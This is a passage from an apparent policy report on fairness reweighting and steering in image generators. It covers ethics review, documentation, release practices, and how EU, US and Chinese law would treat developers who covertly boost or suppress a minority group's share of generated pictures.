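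Once the statement became optional, most authors left it out. Liu, Nanayakkara and colleagues (2022), in *Examining Responsibility and Deliberation in AI Impact Statements and Ethics Reviews*, found a discussion of societal impact in 32.9% of NeurIPS 2021 papers. In a random sample of 231 of these discussions, 33 mentioned malicious users, 26 proposed a way to reduce harm, and only 5 put one into practice. One paper warned that its algorithm could be used "to identify minorities and discriminate against them". It called for ensuring that nobody could use the method harmfully, but did not explain how.

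Among the papers on reweighting and steering, Um and colleagues name the setting that a malicious user would change but build in no protection against it. Other papers call for detection and audits but leave that work to others. Lee and colleagues have put their code on GitHub, and the code for Um and Ye's sampler is also public.

*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) lists reasons why broader impact statements may be poor. The later uses of research are hard to foresee, authors have little guidance, and a good statement takes time that they could spend on the paper itself. For these tools, weak incentives are a better explanation than the difficulty of foresight, since the misuse follows directly from the formula. Authors can write a warning in a sentence or two, but a safeguard takes more work and may not improve a paper's chances of acceptance.

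*Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (2025) finds that music researchers also underuse ethics statements. It calls the NeurIPS checklist long and tedious, and argues that the checklist makes ethics look like bureaucracy and does not reach a paper's readers. NeurIPS now publishes the completed checklist with each accepted paper, so readers can at least find it.

### Whether ethics review changes the research

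The best evidence comes from ICLR, a third leading conference, which publishes all its submissions and reviews. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) searched 47,893 submissions and found 2,498 that reviewers had flagged for ethical concerns. They then compared 446 of the rejected or withdrawn papers with their later public versions.

| Change related to the ethical concern | Papers | Share |
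|---|---|---|
| None that the researchers could see | 217 | 48.7% |
| Mainly to the wording | 153 | 34.3% |
| To methods, procedures or both | 76 | 17.0% |

The changes to methods and procedures included removing personal identifiers, restricting access to data and adding safety evaluations. In a closer reading of 25 review histories, Nishi and colleagues found that authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then dropped those concessions after rejection. They recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier flags when resubmitting a paper, and that conferences review ethics before the experiments are finished.

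These results may understate the effect of review, because they leave out accepted papers, as well as projects that authors abandoned after they were flagged. The study also does not compare ethical objections with technical ones, which authors may ignore just as often. But a warning about reversed settings would count only as a change of wording, so a reviewer who persuaded authors to add one would still not have changed the tool.

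Of the 96 ethics reviews from NeurIPS 2021 that Liu and colleagues read, 66.7% recommended adding material to the paper and 6.3% recommended removing some. One reviewer concluded that the potential for misuse of a type of GAN was not unique to that method and should not prevent acceptance. The same reasoning would apply to almost any reweighting tool, since other tools can already do much the same thing.

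Ethics review can still change a paper. One research team had used 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset that its creators had withdrawn, because an earlier paper had used it. The team agreed to replace the dataset after an ethics reviewer objected.

### Publishing the target and the weights

A datasheet describes how a dataset was made and what it contains, and a model card does the same for a model, including its intended uses and limits. NeurIPS asks authors to document their datasets and models with structured templates like these and to say how well the data represent the intended population.

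For a reweighted generator, these documents could state the target distribution, the source of the reference dataset, the weights, and each group's share of the outputs before and after reweighting. Readers could then check the figures against each other. If a group makes up 10% of the data and has a relative weight of 9, the share formula gives 50% of the outputs. A published share of 15% would mean training had fallen far short of the target or one of the figures was wrong. For a sampler, the documents could state the guidance strength or the noise scale instead of the weights.

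Outsiders can use the percentages that OpenAI published about DALL·E 2's filters to calculate the relative weight, which is why such figures are useful.

Documentation works less well against deliberate suppression. A dishonest developer can leave out the figures that would reveal it, and a person who downloads a model and reverses a sampler's setting has no reason to write a model card.

### What OpenAI disclosed about DALL·E 3

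OpenAI's 2023 system card for DALL·E 3, a document describing the product's risks, discusses demographic balance without stating a target. OpenAI wrote that it wanted pictures of people to reflect a broad range of identities when a prompt left the details open. It acknowledged that the result might not match the population of any specific culture. This aim cannot be checked with the fairness discrepancy, which needs a target share for each group.

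The card reveals a trade-off. OpenAI tested tuned instructions for how ChatGPT rewrites prompts, as well as a second rewrite by another model. Its table shows how closely each combination followed the behaviour the company wanted.

| Instructions to ChatGPT | No second rewriting | Second rewriting by GPT-4 | Second rewriting by fine-tuned GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 60.8 | 71.6 | 71.1 |
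| Tuned | 64.0 | 75.3 | 77.1 |

OpenAI launched the product with tuned instructions but no second rewriting, which kept the system faster and simpler. That version scored 3.2 points higher than the untuned one, while the best combination scored 16.3 points higher. The scores combine several tasks and are meaningful only relative to each other, so they do not measure how often any group appeared.

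DALL·E 3 also used a form of steering. When a classifier flagged an image as sexually suggestive, the system generated it again and used the classifier to guide the new image away from such content. Um and colleagues' minority guidance is similar but uses a classifier for rarity. OpenAI had noticed that pictures of women were especially prone to unrequested suggestive content. Steering away from such content could protect women, but it could also make them rarer in the output if the classifier wrongly flagged ordinary pictures of women. Comparing each group's share of the images with and without steering would help show whether this happened.

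### Staged and gated release

In a staged release, a developer gives a system to a few users and watches what happens before offering it more widely. A gated release restricts access to people who meet certain conditions, such as agreeing to a code of conduct.

Staged release can uncover unintended imbalances. OpenAI first gave an early version of DALL·E 3 to a small number of users and analysed more than 100,000 of their requests. The trial showed a skew towards young, white women, which the company then tried to correct. A similar trial of a reweighting tool could show that it suppresses a group its developers had not thought about.

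Neither kind of release would do much to stop deliberate misuse. Withholding the classifier for minority guidance would have been a real obstacle in 2023, but later samplers need no classifier, and Boost-and-Skip requires only what Um and colleagues call "two minimal changes" to the standard process. Anyone who has read the paper and can run a diffusion model could make those changes without the original code.

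Conference rules also favour openness. NeurIPS does not require authors to release code, but a paper on a new algorithm should explain how to reproduce it. ICML takes the "easy availability of code" into account when it decides which papers to accept, so researchers who restrict access to their code may reduce their chances of acceptance.

Restricting access makes more sense for things that are expensive to recreate, such as demographic labels for the people in a huge dataset. Someone with those labels could delete a group without first building a classifier, though a large developer could probably produce its own labels.

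### Licences that forbid discrimination

NeurIPS recommends that authors who release data or models attach a licence that states their intended uses and limitations. A licence for a reweighting tool could forbid discriminatory use or require users to publish their target distribution.

A general ban would be hard to interpret, because people disagree about the right target, and Friedrich and colleagues defend some deliberate imbalances. A requirement to publish the target would be clearer. The tool's developers would have to discover violations of either rule before they could act, and a generated image contains no record of the weights used. A licence on the code also would not bind someone who wrote a new program from the published formula.

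Experience with datasets suggests that conditions and warnings get lost as material passes from one project to another. The NeurIPS checklist guidelines list "we were unable to find the license for the dataset we used" as an acceptable explanation. The researchers who used 80 Million Tiny Images followed an earlier paper in choosing it, even though the dataset's creators had withdrawn it. These examples do not show whether a ban on discrimination in a licence deters anyone. It might influence companies that check licences carefully, but a government censor would have little reason to obey it.

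### Review by members of affected groups

People from an affected group can notice problems that measuring each group's share of the data would miss, such as a category that combines very different communities or images that all repeat one stereotype. For example, the native speakers who read texts from C4 found that many texts labelled as African American Language showed no features of it.

Conferences cannot assume that authors or reviewers will supply this knowledge. Of the 1,898 papers that Ashurst and colleagues studied, only three had an author at an African institution and ten had one at a South American institution. These figures suggest that few authors were writing from the regions that generators often represent poorly, although an affiliation does not reveal a person's identity.

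Such reviewers will not always agree, as the native speakers' judgements showed, so a developer should consult several and report their disagreements. A group consulted before the tool is finished can influence the categories and the target as well as comment on the documentation.

### The case against restricting release

Auditors and affected communities need many of the same tools a censor would use. RAIGen can find attributes that a generator neglects, and steering can bring some of them back without the model owner's help. If only large companies had these methods, they could still change how often groups appear in their own products' outputs, while outsiders would find it harder to detect or correct the changes. Restricting the methods would also achieve little when a competent programmer can rebuild one from a few equations.

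Ready-made code makes misuse easier for people who could not write it themselves, but those people can already exclude a named group with an ordinary prompt.

Computer security offers another possible approach to disclosure. Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* notes that researchers in that field regularly have to decide when and how to release risky information. They often tell a software maker about a flaw and wait for a repair before publishing. Reweighting has no flaw to repair, because suppression uses the same calculation as correction. Delaying publication would help mainly if auditors used the time to record how often each group appears in existing models' outputs, as a baseline for detecting later suppression.

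A better reply is to release the code openly but build a warning into it. Where group labels are available, the program could calculate each group's relative weight and warn the developer before training if any weight is below 1. With the 99/1 reference dataset, for example, it would warn that the minority's share would fall from 10% to 1%. A censor could easily delete the warning, but a developer who had chosen the reference photographs for their sharpness would learn about the loss in time to prevent it.

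## What laws require, permit and forbid

The main AI laws of the European Union, the United States and China do not mention reweighting, importance weights or target distributions. The most closely related rules cover biased data, disclosure of training data, discriminatory decisions and political content, and most of them have little to do with pictures of people.

To see how far these rules reach, suppose two developers each offer the public an image generator, and a minority makes up 10% of the pictures of people in both training sets. Both developers reweight the data without telling anyone. One gives the minority a relative weight of 9, which raises its share of the output to 50%, and the other gives it a weight of 1/9, which cuts its share to 1.2%.

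### The European Union's bias duties

The most detailed data rules in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Developers of these systems must examine their data for biases that are likely to harm people's safety or fundamental rights, or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures against any they find. The data must also be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the current wording.

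An ordinary image generator probably falls outside these duties. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, is such a product itself, or has a purpose listed in the Act's third annex. That list, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III* page, includes grading students, filtering job applications, scoring credit, assessing asylum claims and influencing elections, but not making pictures. A generator sold to campaigns for swaying voters might qualify. The list also includes placing targeted job advertisements, but it is doubtful whether a program that only draws the picture for an advertisement would qualify.

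The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) could lead to more products being classified as high-risk. If a company presents a system as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, especially where they are feasible and foreseeable. A chatbot that can both draw pictures and rank job applicants could therefore become high-risk. Excluding such uses in the terms of service would not change this if the company's marketing promoted them. A program that only makes images is less likely to be classified as high-risk, since it cannot perform most of the listed high-risk uses. The guidelines are not binding, and according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the Commission has promised a final version by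 the end of 2026.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet either. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus and in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for regulated products. Many systems already on the market by then will be subject to the duties only if their design changes significantly. Regulators may have to decide whether a new set of importance weights is a significant change.

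If the duties did apply to the two developers, the one who boosts the minority could present the weight of 9 as a measure against bias. The minority's output share is 50% and its population share is 10%, but Article 10 requires data to suit the system's purpose, not to match a census. A tool for training skin doctors, for example, might need to show dark skin far more often than it occurs in the population.

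A developer who suppresses the minority through reweighting would have to explain a bias it created. Unlike a developer who deleted the minority's pictures, it could argue that Article 10 is about datasets and that its dataset is representative because the weights change only the loss. The wording leaves room for this argument, but it would be weak because the same article also covers "relevant design choices" and measures against bias.

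### Permission to use sensitive data

Counting the members of each group often requires labels for ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. EU data protection law treats these, but not gender, as special categories of personal data, which companies normally may not process.

The AI Act originally made an exception for providers of high-risk systems who needed such data to find and correct bias. The European Union has now moved that exception to a new Article 4a and extended it to other AI systems and models, which would include an ordinary image generator. Legislators reasoned that biases also arise outside the high-risk category, and that correcting them serves a substantial public interest. The processing must be strictly necessary, and a developer who relies on the exception must meet six conditions:

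- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and up-to-date security measures protect the data.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives or gains access to the data.
- The developer deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- The developer's records explain why the processing was strictly necessary.

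For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a "does not create any obligation" to look for bias. It gives a developer who wants to boost a minority group a lawful way to label people, but does not require a developer who suppresses one to check for bias. The article's exception covers only the detection and correction of bias, so labelling people by ethnicity in order to remove them would not qualify. However, the method of Choi and colleagues needs no group labels, so a developer could use it with a skewed reference dataset to suppress a group without needing the exception.

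The conditions could also make later audits harder. A developer who has deleted the labels cannot use them to check the next version of the model, and outside auditors may not receive them. Developers could partly solve this by keeping the calculated group shares, because totals for a large dataset need not identify anyone.

In January 2026, the National Law Review reported, Europe's data protection authorities said the proposed AI Omnibus should still allow sensitive data to be processed only where strictly necessary. They also wanted a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards. The final text keeps the strict necessity test. Even so, *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, lists the processing of sensitive data among the areas where the Omnibus "weakens or complicates safeguards".

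### Disclosure for general-purpose models

An image generator that is not subject to the high-risk duties may still count as a general-purpose AI model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a text-to-image model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations. The provider of a qualifying model must publish a summary of the training content, even if the model is open-source. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

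The European Commission says in its *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) that one aim of the summary is to help companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data are, so that they can protect the right to non-discrimination. But the Commission also decided not to require providers to disclose the exact mix of data sources, and to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as commercially sensitive.

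Under the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025), providers are asked for the demographic features of their overall data only where the information is readily available, relevant and practicable to provide. They must describe how they removed illegal content, but need not describe how they selected data to make the model more capable.

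These limits would protect a developer that suppresses a group. The general part of the form describes the data after processing but before training, and importance weights take effect during training, so the summary could be the same for weights of 9, 1 and 1/9. Even deleting the group's pictures might not show in the summary. If a developer removed all 50 million pictures of a group from a collection of 500 million, the remaining 450 million would still fall within the form's middle range of 1 million to 1 billion images. If the pictures came from a public dataset, the developer would have to give its "general approach" to choosing which parts to use, but "quality filtering" might be enough.

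The confidential technical documentation that providers must keep for the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, is more likely to reveal reweighting. The Act's Annex XI, as reproduced by Better Regulation (2024), requires it to cover the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the model "is designed to optimise for". Prighter's *Annex XI* page also lists a requirement to explain how the provider selected data and, where applicable, what methods it used to detect identifiable biases. An importance weight is a design choice that changes what the model optimises, so an accurate record should include it. But the AI Office sees the record only if it asks, and providers of free, open-source models are usually exempt.

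Providers of the largest models have further duties. If a model took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the Act presumes that it poses systemic risks, which can include harm to fundamental rights, and the provider must evaluate and reduce them. This threshold is a hundred times the general-purpose one, so an image generator could far exceed the lower threshold without triggering the presumption. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) treats such evaluations as relevant to discrimination, and notes that the Act requires developers to reduce bias in training and the companies that use a system to monitor it.

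People who only adapt a model have little to disclose. They normally become providers only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Reversing a sampler's setting takes no training, so it falls below that threshold.

### Why discrimination law seldom reaches pictures

Older discrimination laws apply alongside the AI Act. EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, in which someone is treated worse because of a protected characteristic, from indirect discrimination, in which a seemingly neutral rule disadvantages a group. *It's complicated* (2025) describes the indirect form as harder to address and says that discrimination against people with overlapping identities is a challenge for traditional law.

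A filter that removes more pictures of one group than of others looks much like indirect discrimination, but laws against indirect discrimination mainly apply in areas such as work, education and access to services. If a generator never produces a picture of a Roma doctor, it is hard to identify anyone who lost a job or was refused a service because of it.

*Epistemic Subordination* (2026) argues that courts identify discrimination by comparing a practice with a neutral baseline, and that generative AI offers none. This is the legal version of what Zheng and colleagues call the missing-target problem. A court would need to decide whether the boosted minority should appear in 10% of the pictures, 50% or some other share before it could say which developer had discriminated. The argument is less persuasive in extreme cases, such as a fall from 10% to 1.2%, which moves the group away from every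 plausible target.

### Neutrality rules for US federal purchases

The US government has no general law on group shares in AI outputs, but it has a policy for the models it buys. President Trump set it out in an order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed on July 23, 2025. The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as a destructive ideology and lists the manipulation of racial or sexual representation in outputs as an example of it. It also criticizes a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, as in the kind of images at issue in the Gemini dispute.

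The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) put the order into practice that December with *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which sets out two principles for language models. "Truth-seeking" requires factual answers that prioritize historical accuracy and state any uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" forbids developers from intentionally encoding partisan or ideological judgements in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them.

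New contracts for language models must include these principles, and agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable. An agency can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. Agencies had until March 11, 2026 to update their purchasing policies, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles*. The guidance is not binding for national security systems, and it expires on December 11, 2027 unless OMB extends it.

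The rules are looser for image generators. The order covers models that produce "natural-language responses", and OMB tells agencies to apply the guidance to image tools "where practicable". The two imaginary developers might therefore face no neutrality clause, even if a federal agency bought their products.

If an agency did include one, the boosting developer would be at risk, because an undisclosed decision to show a group in half of all pictures could count as an ideological judgement. Telling users about the target would be a good defence, since the principle allows judgements that users can readily see. The suppressing developer would break the same rule if it acted for ideological reasons. But if a quality filter caused the loss, it could say that it had not intentionally encoded a judgement.

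Under OMB's minimum requirements, vendors must supply an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users and a way to report problems. None of these would reveal either weight. An agency may also ask about training, content filters, bias tests and any changes made to comply with foreign regulation. In answering the question about foreign regulation, a vendor could have to disclose censorship required by another government, or a correction it had made to meet the EU's bias duties.

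### Do neutrality rules discourage correction?

Supporters see the policy as a condition on what the government buys, not a limit on what companies may build. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes the order's statement that the government "should be hesitant to regulate" models in the private marketplace. On this reading, developers can still correct skewed data, as long as they do not sacrifice accuracy or hide a political aim. OMB's interest in bias tests fits this reading, since vendors have to measure bias to report it.

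Critics focus on what the order treats as bias. Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* contrasts it with President Biden's earlier order, which warned that AI had intensified existing inequities. It asks in a heading whether the new policy is "an invitation to discriminate". If a president calls equity work a harmful ideology, a cautious vendor may drop its corrections to protect its contracts. Most companies would probably rather sell one model to everyone than keep a separate version for the government, so this could also affect ordinary users.

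Both sides are arguing from the wording and the politics, not from evidence about which corrections vendors have kept. The wording does favour inaction, because reweighting data is a deliberate choice that someone might call ideological, while a developer who leaves skewed data alone has not intentionally encoded anything. A vendor worried about its contract would find it safer to do nothing, or to match workforce or population statistics and say so.

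Enforcement may be too weak to have much effect. In a *Lawfare* article, Hickok (2026) criticises OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for giving existing contracts little scrutiny. An agency that relies on a vendor's own tests is unlikely to find reweighting that the vendor has not disclosed.

### State laws and the federal attempt to override them

US states have gone further than Congress, mostly by regulating decisions about people. As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent "algorithmic discrimination" in areas such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The act excluded from that term efforts to widen a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress past discrimination, which would have protected some corrective weighting. But Colorado's legislators soon postponed the act and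 reopened debate about its contents, so it is more useful as an example of how a state can write such a rule than as a guide to what developers must do now.

Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that have the effect of discriminating against protected groups. A Texas law that took effect at the same time forbids developing or using AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a worse result for one group is not enough to prove intent. Suppose a developer trained a model with a weight that suppressed a minority, and the model ended up in a hiring tool that led employers to reject members of that minority. Illinois could act against the employer without knowing why the developer chose the weight, but Texas would need evidence of intent to discriminate. Neither law specifies what share of generated pictures must show a particular group.

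California regulates disclosure instead. Its training-data transparency law, AB 2013, has applied since January 2026 to generative AI offered to Californians, including image generators. Developers must publish a general description of their datasets, including whether they cleaned, processed or modified the data, and for what purpose.

This comes closer to covering reweighting than the EU's public summary does. A developer who deletes or duplicates a group's pictures has modified the dataset and should say why, but one who multiplies the loss on those pictures by 1/9 could claim to have left the data alone. The law could therefore treat resampling and reweighting differently, even though they have the same average effect on training.

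The Trump administration wants to replace such state rules with a single national policy. The president signed an order for this purpose on December 11, 2025, the day OMB issued its guidance, and GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* treats the two as parts of one effort. The order directs the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatens to withhold some federal funds. It singles out Colorado's act, arguing that avoiding unequal effects on protected groups might force a model to give false answers. GovWin IQ's *White House Expands Stance on Federal AI Regulation* predicted that states would contest the order. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so developers still have to follow state rules unless a court blocks them or Congress overrides them.

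### China's two demands

China's rules apply more directly to ordinary image generators. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in force since August 2023, cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 4 requires providers to prevent discrimination when they select training data, design algorithms, and build and improve models. It lists ethnicity, belief, country, region, gender, age, occupation and health, but not sexual orientation. Article 7 requires them to improve the accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data.

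The same Article 4 requires content to uphold "core socialist values". It bans material that incites people to overthrow the state or split the country, undermines national unity, or promotes extremism or ethnic hatred.

A provider can satisfy both demands for most subjects, but they conflict for some minorities. A picture of Uyghur dancers in festival dress is unlikely to cause trouble, but a picture of Uyghurs in a detention camp could count as undermining national unity. The simplest way to avoid generating the second picture is to remove much of the training material about Uyghurs, which also removes ordinary portraits, recipes and family stories. If a filter discards 40% of the documents about a minority and 1% of all others, the minority's relative weight is 0.6/0.99, or 0.61. A minority that started with 10% of the data would end up with 6.3%.

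That loss could breach the duty to prevent discrimination, but in practice a provider has more reason to fear a forbidden image than a missing one. Anyone can save and report a forbidden image, whereas people notice a missing group only when someone counts. Boosting the minority's share can make forbidden images more likely, because extra material from foreign websites or exile communities is more likely to contain banned subjects. A provider could safely use approved material instead, but this would narrow what the model shows about the group even as the group's share rose.

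China's standards put some limit on how often models refuse to answer. Under TC260-003, a 2024 technical document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, providers should test their models on questions the models should answer, including questions about ethnicity, customs and gender. A model should refuse no more than 5% of them. This discourages blanket refusals to discuss a minority, but a model can pass by giving approved answers, and the test does not measure how often a group appears in pictures.

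Under Article 19 of the measures, inspectors can require a provider to explain the source, size and type of its training data, its labelling rules and how its algorithms work. They could uncover a weight of 1/9 this way. But the authorities that enforce the ban on discrimination also enforce the content rules, and the restrictions on Chinese language models show that those rules produce some suppression. An inspector would have little reason to object to a weight that hides a politically sensitive minority.

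### Which rules would catch covert suppression?

Some laws prescribe a process for handling data, some require disclosure, and others regulate the outcome of a decision or the viewpoint in the output. The table shows how they apply to the two developers.

| Rule | Mainly regulates | Minority secretly boosted to 50% | Minority secretly cut to 1.2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk duties | Process | Defensible if it suits the system's purpose | Probably a breach, but an ordinary image generator is not covered |
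| EU general-purpose duties | Disclosure | Belongs in confidential records | Belongs in confidential records, need not appear in the public summary |
| US federal purchasing rules | Viewpoint | Risky if an agency applies them to images | A breach only if deliberate and ideological |
| California's AB 2013 | Disclosure | Reportable if the developer changed the dataset | Reportable if the developer changed the dataset |
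| Illinois employment rule | Outcome | Matters only if it skews decisions about workers | Matters only if it skews decisions about workers |
| Texas AI law | Intent | Unlawful only with intent to discriminate illegally | Unlawful only with intent to discriminate illegally |
| China's 2023 measures | Process and viewpoint | Acceptable if the content is politically safe | Forbidden on paper, unlikely to matter if the subject is sensitive |

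Process rules would be the most direct way to stop a developer from suppressing a minority group, because they would require the developer to look for the bias and act on it. However, in the EU they don't cover ordinary generators, and in China they compete with political demands. Outcome rules work without access to the developer's code or motives, but they apply only when a decision has harmed someone. Viewpoint rules can catch a slanted answer that a user sees, but they are poorly suited to detecting that a group is missing, since each picture can look harmless by itself.

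Disclosure rules depend on developers' honesty, and none of those above requires a developer to publish each group's share of the outputs before and after weighting. The confidential EU records probably offer the best chance of discovering the weight of 1/9, but the AI Office would need a reason to ask for them. An outside researcher could provide one by counting each group in the generator's pictures. National equality bodies may also obtain documents held under the AI Act from the authorities that supervise AI products. The EU requires those authorities to request missing documents from the developer where necessary, but an equality body would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

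The law hardly applies to a private person who downloads an open model and reverses its sampler, because that person has trained nothing, has no dataset to describe and sells nothing to a government. It would apply only if the person offered the altered generator to others or used its pictures in a way that another rule forbids.
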